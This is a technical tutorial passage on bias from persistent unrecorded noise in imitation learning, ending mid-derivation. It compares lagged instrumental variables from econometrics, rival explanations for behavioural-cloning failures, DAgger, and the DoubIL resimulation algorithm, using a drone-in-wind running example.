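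The result reversed when the simulated bank moved its rate gradually and the disturbances were independent. The true immediate response to inflation was 0.30. GMM estimates averaged 0.307, while ordinary regression estimates averaged 0.109 and had more than three times the mean squared error. Whether ordinary regression is the better choice therefore depends on how the decision-maker behaves as well as on the noise.

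For a more realistic test, Carvalho and colleagues used the Smets–Wouters model, a larger model fitted to US data. In it, policy disturbances cause 4.88 per cent of the variance of inflation and 2.73 per cent of the variance of output. The disturbances also have little persistence, with a correlation of 0.12 between quarters. The instruments this time were current and past wages and production costs, because lags of inflation and output gave GMM worse results. Over another 50,000 samples of 80 quarters, the average estimates were:

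| Coefficient | True value | Ordinary regression | GMM | Mean squared error of GMM relative to regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the previous rate | 0.81 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 5.98 |
| Response to inflation | 2.03 | 1.539 | 1.845 | 2.08 |
| Response to the output gap | 0.08 | 0.061 | 0.093 | 6.42 |
| Response to a change in the output gap | 0.22 | 0.092 | 0.132 | 0.99 |

Ordinary regression underestimates the response to inflation by about a quarter, and GMM comes closer on three of the four coefficients, but the regression estimates are more precise. Carvalho and colleagues also put the estimated rules back into the model and simulated how the economy would respond to a policy shock. This is like testing a learned policy by running it instead of comparing its coefficients with the expert's. The average estimates from both methods led to nearly the same behaviour as the true rule,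 and individual regression estimates strayed from that behaviour less than individual GMM estimates did.

With 150 quarters instead of 80, the average GMM estimate of the inflation response rose to 1.988, close to the true value of 2.03. The regression estimate barely moved, from 1.539 to 1.549. The GMM estimates still varied more, and their mean squared error was nearly three times as large. But their variance should keep falling as the sample grows, while the bias of regression will remain. A central bank produces four observations a year, while a drone can log thousands of steps in a few minutes, so regression's lower error in small samples matters much less for robots. In the running example, only the wind moves the drone off target, which also makes γ equal to 1.

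Carvalho and colleagues then estimated a rule for the actual Fed, using data from 1960 to 2007 and the same kinds of instruments as Clarida and colleagues. Before Volcker, the estimated response to inflation was 0.86 with instruments and 0.90 with ordinary regression. For Volcker and Greenspan together, it was 1.97 with instruments and 1.99 with ordinary regression, which reduced the standard error from 0.41 to 0.30.

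This agreement is weaker evidence of small bias than it looks, because both methods would also agree if persistent disturbances biased them equally, as happened in the simulation with a persistence of 0.8. Using 24 instruments for 77 to 114 quarters of data can also pull the instrumental variable estimate towards the ordinary regression estimate, as the random quarters of birth did in the schooling data. Carvalho and colleagues cite stronger evidence that the bias is small, namely that policy shocks explain only a small part of the variation in inflation and output.

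The choice of state variable mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Fed's staff prepare forecasts for its policy meetings, and the Fed releases them about five years later. For the Greenspan and Bernanke years, ordinary regression gave an inflation response of 1.81 with these forecasts as the state and 1.19 with the inflation figures available at the time. The margins of error are wide, but the difference illustrates why an imitator also has to know what information the expert was using.

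### The dispute over lagging

Political scientists also turned to past values. In *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (2017), Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky counted 77 articles from 2014 in eight prominent political science journals that used lagged explanatory variables. In 54 of them, the researchers either gave confounding or reverse causation as the reason or gave no reason. Most of these researchers replaced X_t with X_{t-1} in the regression, the shortcut that gave a slope of -0.375 for the drone instead of -0.5.

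Bellemare and colleagues worked out what the shortcut estimates when there is an unrecorded confounder U:

Y_t = βX_t + δU_t + noise

X_t = rX_{t-1} + gU_t + noise

U_t = fU_{t-1} + noise

With unlimited data, a regression of Y_t on X_{t-1} gives

βr + fg(βg + δ)Var(U) / ((1 - fr)Var(X))

The first term is the effect of X weakened by one period of fading, which many researchers would accept as a cautious estimate. The second term is the bias, which disappears if the confounder does not persist (f = 0) or does not affect X (g = 0), although if g = 0 there was no confounding to escape. Researchers who lag a variable to avoid confounding are therefore assuming what Bellemare and colleagues call "no dynamics among unobservables". Bellemare and colleagues regard this assumption as untestable, because a direct test would require data on U.

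One of their examples is a study of whether governments pass laws against human trafficking after a US report criticizes them. Activist pressure could cause both the criticism and the law. Using last year's report instead of this year's helps only if the pressure does not carry over between years, which is unlikely for an activist campaign.

In their simulations, lagging was often worse than doing nothing. Each data set had 100 units observed for 50 periods, and X kept half of its value from one period to the next. When the confounder had a weak effect on X (g = 0.5), the lagged regression had a larger typical error than the naive one once f exceeded about 0.5. When the effect was strong (g = 2), the threshold was about 0.25. The naive regression almost always found effects that did not exist, and so did the lagged regression unless the confounder had little persistence.

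Bellemare and colleagues note that X_{t-1} is also a valid instrument for X_t if the confounder has no dynamics. The economist Robert Reed had recommended the same use of lags in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables To Avoid Simultaneity* (2015) for cases in which X and Y affect each other. Bellemare and colleagues thought his advice was unlikely to work for confounding in general. They also tried the panel methods that use older lags as instruments. These did better than simple lagging but were still biased and often produced false positives.

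In his blog series *'Metrics Monday*, Bellemare (2019) summarizes a more direct study of lagged instruments that he did with Yu Wang. They allow the confounder to persist and ask whether an imperfect lagged instrument is still better than ordinary regression. If the lagged variable has no direct effect on the present outcome and no effect on the confounder, using it as an instrument can reduce both the bias and the typical error, depending on the parameters. If it has either effect, the instrument increases both, and false positives become almost certain.

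A drone could have either link. The first exists if the pilot judges speed from the last two positions. The second would arise near a building, where the drone's position determines how much wind it meets over the next few steps. The running example has neither link, so a lagged instrument should help somewhat even in persistent wind. How much it helps depends on how quickly the wind fades.

### Wind that fades but never stops

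If the wind follows the same pattern as Cochrane's policy disturbance, e_t = ρe_{t-1} + u_t, any two disturbances are correlated, however far apart they are. The noise span is therefore infinite, and no earlier state is a strictly valid instrument. The question is whether the bias becomes negligible if the learner uses states from far enough back.

When the state from k steps earlier is the instrument, the formula for slightly invalid instruments gives a bias of Cov(s_{t-k}, e_t)/C_k, where C_k = Cov(s_{t-k}, s_t). Only a fraction ρ^k of the disturbance at time t-k remains at time t, and the shocks since then are independent of the earlier state. The numerator is therefore ρ^k c, where c = Cov(s_t, e_t).

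To find c, substitute the equation of motion s_t = λs_{t-1} + Be_{t-1} together with e_t = ρe_{t-1} + u_t:

c = ρ(λc + B Var(e)), so c = Bρ Var(e) / (1 - λρ)

The variance of the state follows from taking the variance of both sides of the equation of motion:

C_0 = Var(s_t) = (B² Var(e) + 2λBc) / (1 - λ²)

Taking the covariance of the same equation with s_{t-k} then gives each later value from the one before:

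C_k = λC_{k-1} + Bρ^{k-1}c

The bias at lag k is ρ^k c/C_k, and k = 0 is behavioural cloning. For the drone, with λ = 0.5, B = 1 and a true slope of -0.5, a slowly fading wind and a quickly fading one give these results:

| Instrument | Bias, ρ = 0.8 | Learned slope | Bias, ρ = 0.3 | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloning) | 0.429 | -0.071 | 0.196 | -0.304 |
| State 1 step back | 0.369 | -0.131 | 0.084 | -0.416 |
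| State 2 steps back | 0.340 | -0.160 | 0.043 | -0.457 |
| State 3 steps back | 0.324 | -0.176 | 0.024 | -0.476 |
| State 4 steps back | 0.314 | -0.186 | 0.014 | -0.486 |
| Limit | 0.300 | -0.200 | 0 | -0.500 |

Using the state from three steps back as the instrument removes almost nine tenths of the cloning error when the wind fades quickly, but when it fades slowly, even the oldest state in the log removes less than a third.

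The reason is that an old state is related to the present one in two ways. The pilot corrects only part of a deviation at each step, so some of the old deviation remains, and this part shrinks by the factor λ per step. The wind that was blowing then is also partly still blowing, and this part shrinks by ρ. Solving the recursion shows that C_k is a sum of a multiple of λ^k and a multiple of ρ^k. If ρ is smaller than λ, the remaining deviation eventually dominates and the bias falls towards zero, roughly by a factor of ρ/λ per step. If ρ is larger, the wind dominates, and the bias settles at

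(ρ - λ) / B

The learned slope then tends to K + (ρ - λ)/B. Since λ = A + BK, this equals (ρ - A)/B, which does not depend on K. In a wind with ρ = 0.8, the oldest states give a slope of -0.2 for every pilot whose closed-loop factor lies between 0 and 0.8. A drone flying with this slope has a closed-loop factor of A + B(ρ - A)/B = ρ, so it reproduces the persistence of the wind. This is Cochrane's result again, and it matches exactly for a pilot who corrects the whole deviation at every step. In that case λ is zero, and cloning and every lag give the same slope.

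In the slowly fading wind, the clone's typical deviation from the target is about four times the pilot's. The limiting slope of -0.2 is only a partial improvement, but it reduces the deviation to about twice the pilot's.

The usual checks would not reveal the remaining error. In the slowly fading wind, the previous state correlates at 0.93 with the current one, so the first-stage F would be high. Using the states three and four steps back as instruments gives slopes of -0.176 and -0.186, which an overidentification test would need a long log to tell apart. Still older states give slopes that are even closer together and also wrong.

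In fact no test on this log could settle the matter. Combining the equation of motion with the equation for the wind gives

s_{t+1} = (λ + ρ)s_t - λρs_{t-1} + Bu_t

Swapping λ and ρ leaves this equation unchanged. The states determine the actions, because a_t = (s_{t+1} - As_t)/B, so a pilot with a slope of -0.5 in a wind with ρ = 0.8 produces the same records as a more sluggish pilot with a slope of -0.2 in a wind with ρ = 0.5. Using very old instruments always assigns the slower of the two rates to the pilot. Jondeau and colleagues cite Glenn Rudebusch's finding of a similar ambiguity at the Fed, where the data can hardly distinguish a bank that moves its interest rate gradually from one that reacts at once but has persistent disturbances.

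Someone who knows the aircraft or the weather may be able to say which rate is slower. A second source of movement that doesn't enter the recorded action can also help. If it outlasts the wind, old states stay related to the present position after the wind has faded, and the bias again tends to zero. If it fades sooner, the lagged instruments still fail, but the two pilots no longer produce the same data, so a learner that models the noise explicitly may be able to tell them apart.

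Even when the wind fades quickly, using an older state as the instrument makes the estimate less precise. With ρ = 0.3, the correlation between the current state and the instrument is 0.70 at one step, 0.41 at two, 0.22 at three and 0.12 at four. The estimate's random error is roughly inversely proportional to this correlation, so the state four steps back needs about 36 times as much data as the previous state for the same precision. Older states can remove the bias only if the noise fades faster than the correlation between the controlled system's current and past states. In practice, the log must also be long enough to give a usable estimate from the correlation that remains.

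## Why imitators repeat their own actions: rival explanations, 2005 to 2021

While economists argued over lagged instruments, robotics researchers found that driving policies trained by behavioral cloning tended to repeat their last action, such as continuing to turn or staying stopped.

LeCun, Muller and colleagues gave an early explanation in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, which describes a 2005 project that taught a half-metre truck to avoid obstacles in parks and gardens. A person drove the truck by remote control, and a neural network learned to predict the steering from a single pair of camera images. Using several images in a row would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but the researchers decided against it because successive images also reveal the current rate of turn. People steer smoothly, so that rate is an excellent predictor of the next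 steering angle. The researchers reasoned, without a test drive, that the network would learn to keep turning at the same rate and the robot "would simply turn in circles".

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured a similar failure in a simulator. A programmed expert with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian drove for 100 hours in one town. The cloned policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The researchers trained one version on 10 hours of this data and another on all 100, then tested both on set routes through an empty second town in unfamiliar weather. With 10 hours of data, the car reached its goal in 90.7 per cent of attempts and ran out of time in 4 per cent. With 100 hours, success fell to 55.3 per cent and timeouts rose to 42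 per cent.

Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. A car at a red light spends nearly all of its time waiting, so a car that is stationary at one moment in the recordings is almost always stationary at the next. The network learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, and the car has trouble setting off again. More data did not always make this worse, as timeouts fell from 12.7 to 7.7 per cent in the second town with familiar weather. Results also varied a good deal with the random starting point of training, but across repeated runs inertia failures still tended to become more common with more data.

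### Causal confusion

One explanation is that the learner treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network given images of both the road and the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to predict braking from a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

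To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a symbol on the screen. The comparison policies had identical networks and demonstrations but did not see the previous action. Policies that did see it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better but played worse.

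De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a study of driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better, but the network without this information drove almost twice as far.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrow the diagnosis to copying the previous action. They expect trouble when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can easily recover past actions from its input. Suppose each recording lasts 100 steps and a traffic light turns green once. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is right at 99 steps, while one that responds to the light but misreads it 2 per cent of the time is right at 98, so the copying policy scores better. On the road, however, the copying policy repeats its own last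 action, which was to brake, so it never sets off.

In six simulated movement tasks, Wen and colleagues found that previous actions predicted the next action better for the clones than for the expert. The clones with the most predictable actions also tended to perform worst.

### The covariate-shift reply

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures happen but dispute that confounding causes them. De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder, but both are in the recorded data, and the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. E[a | s] therefore equals E[a | do(s)], and cloning recovers the expert's rule given unlimited data that cover every state and a model that can represent the rule. A policy that read the traffic light perfectly would be right at all 100 steps and would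 beat the copying policy. The copying policy wins only when the learner has too little data, or too limited a model, to find the better rule.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the states in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. Every cloned policy makes some mistakes, and each mistake changes its later inputs. When the input includes the previous action, a mistake affects the very next decision. For example, if a car brakes by mistake, its next input lists "braking" as the previous action, which is a strong cue to brake again.

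If a clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its errors can grow to at most about T²ε mistakes over T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, that allows 100 mistakes, or one at every step. A policy with the same error rate on the states it reaches itself would make Tε mistakes on average, or one in this example.

To support their diagnosis, Spencer and colleagues ran ordinary cloning on standard simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations for each. Cloning came close to the expert on most of them. On a walking-robot task, for example, it scored 5,349 and the expert scored 5,496. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different models. This is good evidence that those failures had no hidden cause. Spencer and colleagues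 also conclude that the standard tasks are too easy to show the errors that robots make in practice.

They concede that an unrecorded confounder would be different and would harm the clone even with unlimited data. Shao and colleagues recast the brake example as a case of hidden confounding, in which a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the brake light. The hazard is an unrecorded confounder only if it is out of the camera's view; otherwise the reply holds. The programmed expert in the inertia experiment knew about cars and pedestrians that the camera may have missed, so that experiment is not a clean test of either explanation.

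### A disturbance outside the record

Swamy and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that the 2019 examples contain no confounder. They offer unrecorded persistent noise as another plausible reason for the repeated actions. Besides the pilot in the wind, they mention a driver whose car has sticky brakes. If the log records the actual braking, it will show the brakes still on after the driver has released the pedal. The stuck brakes also slow the car, so the log pairs low speed with braking at moments when the driver wanted to go.

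In the drone example, the wrong rule fits the recordings better than the right one even with unlimited data, so collecting more data would not correct the learner. The clone also repeats its own actions more than the pilot does. In still air, the pilot's corrections halve at each step, while the clone's shrink by only a quarter. That makes the clone sluggish, but a car that never sets off is harder to explain this way.

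The explanation does not fit the inertia experiment well either. Codevilla and colleagues deliberately pushed the steering off course for half a second to two seconds at a time, but they trained the network only on the expert's corrections. The disturbance moved the car but was not part of the steering the network learned to copy, so it could not mislead the network the way wind does.

### More data, less history or another question

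The three explanations lead to different expectations about the obvious remedies:

| Explanation | More demonstrations of the same kind | Removing past actions from the input | Asking the expert about the learner's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | May not help while the misleading cue still predicts the expert's actions | Helps if the past action was the misleading cue | Helps, because the answers show which cues the expert ignores |
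| Covariate shift | Helps if the data cover enough states and the model can represent the expert's rule | May help by weakening the feedback, but loses information | Helps, because the answers cover the missing states |
| Persistent disturbance | Does not remove the error | Does not remove the error, because the current state also reflects the disturbance | Removes the error, because the answers do not contain the disturbance |

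The extra 90 hours of driving came from the same town and added little variety, so the decline in performance from 10 to 100 hours is weaker evidence against covariate shift than it seems. Spencer and colleagues promise success only when the data cover every state. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, more demonstrations eventually fixed some of the policies that received the previous action as input, which would not have happened if a persistent disturbance were the cause.

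Removing the past has a cost, which Wen and colleagues measured. They hid all velocities from the learner, so that a single frame showed where a robot's joints were but not how they were moving. Adding a second frame supplied the missing information and also made copying possible. Their remedy trains a second network to guess the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that defeat the guess. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy is under no pressure to discard information that the two actions share. These are the average rewards on three of the six tasks:

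| Simulated robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | -38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Imitators did better with two frames than with one on five of the six tasks, so removing the history would usually have hurt performance. Removing all information about the previous action also hurt performance in some tasks. When the second network did not receive the current action, the reward for Hopper fell from 1,086 to 322. Park and Levine's scripted demonstrators give another reason to keep the history, because the current state alone did not show which plan they were following.

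None of this would help the drone, whose clone never saw a past action in the first place.

### How DAgger works

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010; conference version 2011) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation). The algorithm first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, and the expert labels each one with the right action. The algorithm adds these labeled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats. It finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

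Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Training the cloned kart on more laps by a human expert did not stop it from falling off, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which used one lap of about 1,000 expert labels per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. These missing states are enough to explain the failure, though it looks like the inertia problem. The player trained with DAgger learned to free itself even though its input included its last six actions.

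DAgger also handles a persistent disturbance, for a different reason. When the learner flies in the wind, its position still carries information about the current gust. But DAgger trains on the pilot's answer, -0.5 s_t, instead of the recorded heading, -0.5 s_t + e_t, so ordinary regression returns a coefficient of -0.5. Swamy and colleagues note that the averaged answers are exactly E[a | do(s)].

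This depends on the expert answering a question. If the pilot instead takes over the controls and the log records the drone's heading, the label again includes the wind's effect. A first batch of ordinary recordings also remains biased, and its influence fades only as the expert's answers accumulate.

Such answers are hard to get from people. Spencer and colleagues point out that it is mentally demanding for a human to supply controls quickly without seeing them take effect. De Haan and colleagues add that nobody should put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into. The number of questions can also be very large. For a simulated humanoid, Wen and colleagues gave DAgger 500,000 answers, which would take a person almost 140 hours at one per second. DAgger's reward was still only 812, compared with the expert's 4,963.

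De Haan and colleagues questioned the expert only to find out which inputs it relies on. This approach beat DAgger on two tasks with far fewer questions, but it did not work on the Atari games.

Spencer and colleagues propose replacing the expert with a simulator. One version of their method, ALICE, runs the learner in simulation to see which states it visits, then gives the demonstrations from those states more weight. This can correct covariate shift if the expert visited all the states the learner will visit. It cannot remove a persistent disturbance, because reweighting the states does not change the average recorded action in each one. With normally distributed shocks, the reweighted drone log would still give a slope of -0.25.

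### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one cause. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* treats failures in continuous control as compounding errors. It recommends adding noise during data collection and, if the robot is stable without feedback, predicting several actions at a time and executing them without new observations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also attributes such failures to covariate shift, but it adds that demonstrations may not fully reflect what the expert intended, so even a perfect copy of them can perform badly.

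In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) list current examples, such as robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. They note the dispute over whether to call this causal confusion or covariate shift, and regard it as a continuing hazard either way.

Their own case involves a large pretrained policy that proposes an action b. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over with an action h, and a small network learns the correction h - b. It seems natural to show the small network b as well. But if its output is Δ, its error is

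Δ - (h - b) = (b + Δ) - h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs b + Δ and is trained to copy the operator. A network that takes b as input can produce any such policy by subtracting b from the policy's output, so learning the correction becomes the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, and the large policy's skill goes unused.

Guo and colleagues solve this by leaving b out of the input. When they tested a real robot on inserting a plug into a socket, their full method raised the success rate from 10 to 53.3 per cent with two hours of human data.

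They say that no amount of data removes the shortcut. The equivalence does hold for any data set, but cloning an operator from scratch is not harmful in itself. By their own account, the problem is that a small network cannot learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. This is close to the diagnosis of Spencer and colleagues, and it differs from the wind case, where the clone stays wrong however many recordings it is trained on. Comparing the cloned policy with an estimate from the same log that uses past states as instruments can give some evidence about which problem is present, since a persistent disturbance should make the two differ.

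## The 2022 model and the resimulation algorithm DoubIL

The ratio estimator is enough for the drone because both the pilot's rule and the drone's dynamics are linear. Most real policies and most machines' responses are nonlinear. In 2022, Swamy and colleagues extended the use of past states to nonlinear cases with two algorithms. DoubIL uses a simulator of the machine to replay each step of the log with fresh noise, while ResiduIL needs no simulator.

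### The model and its instrument

As in the running example, each shock lasts for exactly two actions. The expert's policy π_E and the law of motion T can now be any functions, and T may add randomness of its own:

s_t = T(s_{t-1}, π_E(s_{t-1}) + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2})

a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}

The shock u_{t-1} appears in both lines, which causes the confounding. The instrument is again the previous state, s_{t-1}. As in the running example, independence holds because s_{t-1} contains no shock newer than u_{t-2}, and exclusion holds because the expert reacts only to the current state. Since T can now be any function, Swamy and colleagues have to assume relevance, meaning that s_{t-1} affects s_t.

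The older shock u_{t-2} affects both a_{t-2} and a_{t-1}, so it moves both the instrument and the current state. Standard accounts of instruments leave out such a common cause, but Swamy and colleagues prove that the instrument remains valid with it. This is because the shock has ended by the time of a_t. The shock also makes the instrument stronger. For example, if a pilot corrected the whole deviation at every step, none of the old position would carry over into the new one, but the shared shock would still give successive positions a correlation of 0.5.

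Swamy and colleagues credit earlier work that used a system's history as an instrument. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, wanted to predict the total future reward from each state. This value should equal the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor. If the value is a weighted sum of features φ with weights θ, the weights come from a regression of the reward r_t on φ_t - γφ_{t+1}. The trouble is that φ_{t+1} describes the one next state that happened to occur, not the average over all possible next states. This puts noise into the input of the regression and biases it. The current features φ_t are fixed before that noise arises, so Bradtke and Barto used them as the instrument:

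θ = [Σ φ_t (φ_t - γφ_{t+1})ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ φ_t r_t

This is the ratio estimator in matrix form. Hefny, Downey and Gordon (2015), in *Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning*, used features of the past as instruments to remove noise from estimates of a system's state, and then learned the system's dynamics from the cleaned estimates. They left controlled systems to future work.

### Why the noise has to be additive

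An earlier result seems to rule out what Swamy and colleagues do. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; conference version 2020) studies when a learner can match an expert's performance given recordings of the expert and a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which but not how. Its main example is a driver who watches the tail light of the car in front but is filmed from above, where the light is not visible. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a simplified version in which the front car slows down half of the time and the driver accelerates the rest of the time. A clone can learn only that the driver accelerates half of the time, so it accelerates at random and earns half of the driver's reward.

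Zhang and colleagues' π-backdoor criterion requires a set of variables, all available to the learner, that blocks every connection between the action and the reward except the action's own effect. They prove that the diagram guarantees successful imitation if and only if such a set exists. In that case, the learner only needs to clone the action from the variables in the set. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to a series of actions by working backwards from the last one.

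A drone policy that sees only the current position does not meet the criterion, because the shock u_{t-1} connects a_t to a_{t-1}, and the reward for the flight may also depend on a_{t-1}. But failing the criterion means only that no policy works for every system with the same diagram. Swamy and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that the noise is added to the expert's action, which a diagram cannot express.

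The two results also have different goals. Zhang and colleagues have the learner's action replace the whole recorded action, including the wind's contribution. A learner that saw the full history could meet their criterion, and in still air it would reproduce the recorded flights, including the swerves. Swamy and colleagues want the learner to reproduce only the pilot's intended action.

When the noise is additive, subtracting the expert's policy from the recorded action leaves only the noise. If a gust instead had twice the effect at twice the distance from the target, the action would be a_t = π_E(s_t) + s_t e_t. The remainder, s_t e_t, would not average to zero given the previous state, because part of the gust in e_t also moved s_t. Swamy and colleagues note that without additivity, an instrument can give only upper and lower bounds on the policy.

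With additive noise, the independence condition can also be weaker. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, point out that the noise only has to average zero at every value of the instrument. Gusts that are stronger near a building would therefore not violate this condition, as long as they still averaged zero there.

### One condition for every past state

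Moving the policy to the left-hand side of the action equation gives

a_t - π_E(s_t) = u_t + u_{t-1}

Both shocks are independent of s_{t-1} and have mean zero, so averaging over all moments with the same previous state gives

E[a_t - π_E(s_t) | s_{t-1}] = 0

Economists call this a conditional moment restriction. It turns the search for the expert's policy into a search for a policy π that satisfies the same equation at every value of s_{t-1}. For instance, take all the moments that came one step after the drone was a metre to the right. The actions that π proposes at those moments must have the same average as the recorded actions. With p(s | z) as the probability density of the current state when the previous one was z, the condition is

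E[a_t | s_{t-1} = z] = ∫ π(s) p(s | z) ds

A large enough log determines everything in this equation except π. In the running example, the recorded actions average -0.375z and the positions average 0.75z, so a straight-line policy must have a slope of -0.375/0.75 = -0.5.

The expert's policy always satisfies the restriction, but other policies may satisfy it as well. If π and π_E both do, then their difference d averages zero at every previous state:

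E[d(s_t) | s_{t-1}] = 0

The solution is unique if the only function d with this property is zero everywhere. This requirement is called the completeness condition, which Hartford and colleagues attribute to Newey and Powell. With finitely many states, the table of probabilities p(s | z) must have full rank, so that there are as many independent equations as unknown actions.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than relevance. Imagine a drone that can be on the left, in the centre or on the right, with these probabilities for its next position:

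| Previous position | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The previous position is clearly relevant, but it gives only two equations, which cannot determine three actions. Adding 3 to the policy's action on the left and right and subtracting 7 in the centre changes neither average, since 0.6·3 - 0.3·7 + 0.1·3 = 0 and the other row gives the same terms in reverse order. If the log also contains flights that were previously in the centre, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same change shifts their average action by -3, so the restriction rules out that change.

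Limiting the set of candidate policies can also make the solution unique. If the pilot's rule must be a straight line through the origin, any past state correlated with the current one is enough to determine it.

Even when the solution is unique, a finite log may not be enough to find it. The running example satisfies completeness when the shocks are normally distributed. But suppose a policy oscillates around the correct one, completing one full wave per standard deviation of the position. Averaging over the possible next positions shrinks the oscillation to about 0.02 per cent of its size, which is too small to detect in any realistic log. Hartford and colleagues mention that, to prove that the estimates converge, Newey and Powell also restrict the set of candidate functions.

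To compare policies that satisfy the restriction only approximately, Swamy and colleagues use the projected error, or PRMSE. It squares the average error at each previous state, averages these squares over the log and takes the root:

PRMSE(π) = √E[(E[a_t - π(s_t) | s_{t-1}])²]

A drone policy with slope k has a projected error of 1.5σ|k + 0.5|. This is 0.375σ for the clone, whose slope is -0.25, and zero for the pilot's rule, whose slope is -0.5.

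### DeepIV and the need for two draws

DoubIL adapts DeepIV (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017), an algorithm designed for problems such as airline pricing. An airline wants to know how ticket prices affect sales, but conferences raise both and do not appear in its data. Fuel cost is the instrument because it affects sales only through ticket prices.

DeepIV has two stages, like two-stage least squares. In the first, a neural network learns the full distribution of the price at each fuel cost. The average price would be enough if sales responded to price in a straight line, but not if the response is curved. In the second stage, another network h learns to predict sales from price. Its loss compares the recorded sales y with the average of h over all the prices that the first network considers possible at that fuel cost z:

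(y - E[h(p̂) | z])², with p̂ drawn from the first network

Networks learn by following the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in their parameters would alter it. Here the gradient is -2 times a product of two averages:

(y - E[h(p̂) | z]) · E[h′(p̂) | z]

where h′ is the derivative of h with respect to its parameters. In practice, the program estimates each average from random draws. If it uses the same draw for both, it estimates the average of a product, which generally differs from the product of the averages. Two independent draws solve the problem. Swamy and colleagues call this the double-sample issue and trace it to work on reinforcement learning from 1995.

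Hartford and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that needs only one draw:

E[(y - h(p̂))² | z]

This is ordinary regression on simulated prices. Its loss is an upper bound on the correct loss, but they had no guarantee that minimizing the bound would give the right answer. They expected it to do worse with unlimited data and computing, but in their simulations it tended to do better under practical limits on computing, because its gradients are less noisy.

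### DoubIL step by step

In imitation learning, the current state takes the place of the price and the previous state takes the place of the fuel cost. DeepIV would have to learn the distribution of the next state from scratch. DoubIL splits that task into two parts:

p(s_t | s_{t-1}) = Σ p(a | s_{t-1}) T(s_t | s_{t-1}, a), summed over the possible actions a

A simulator supplies T, so the learner only has to estimate how the recorded actions are distributed in each state. Swamy and colleagues expect this to need much less data when states are more complex than actions, as they usually are. The pseudocode has three steps:

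1. Clone the expert in the usual way, to get a policy π₁ that gives a distribution of actions in each state.
2. For each recorded previous state s_{t-1}, draw an action from π₁ and run the simulator for one step. This gives a new current state, s̃_t. Pair it with the action a_t from the log.
3. Fit a second policy, π₂, by regressing the recorded actions on the resimulated states.

The name DoubIL refers to the two rounds of imitation learning. The simulator contains no wind, so all the noise in step 2 comes from π₁, which has learned it as part of the spread of the recorded actions.

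The clone's bias is useful in DoubIL because the simulated drone has to move as the real one did in the wind. After a position z, the real drone's next position averages 0.75z, and the clone reproduces this average because its slope is -0.25. The pilot's true rule with fresh, independent noise would give an average of 0.5z. A learner that used those positions would divide -0.375 by 0.5 and get a slope of -0.75 instead of the true -0.5.

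### The second regression on the drone

Swamy and colleagues correctly argue that s̃_t and a_t have no shock in common. They conclude that the average recorded action given s̃_t is the interventional target, E[a | do(s)], and that ordinary regression in step 3 therefore recovers the expert's policy. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, shows that this conclusion is false in the running example.

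Let the clone be perfect, with the right slope and the right spread. The resimulated position is then

s̃_t = 0.75 s_{t-1} + w

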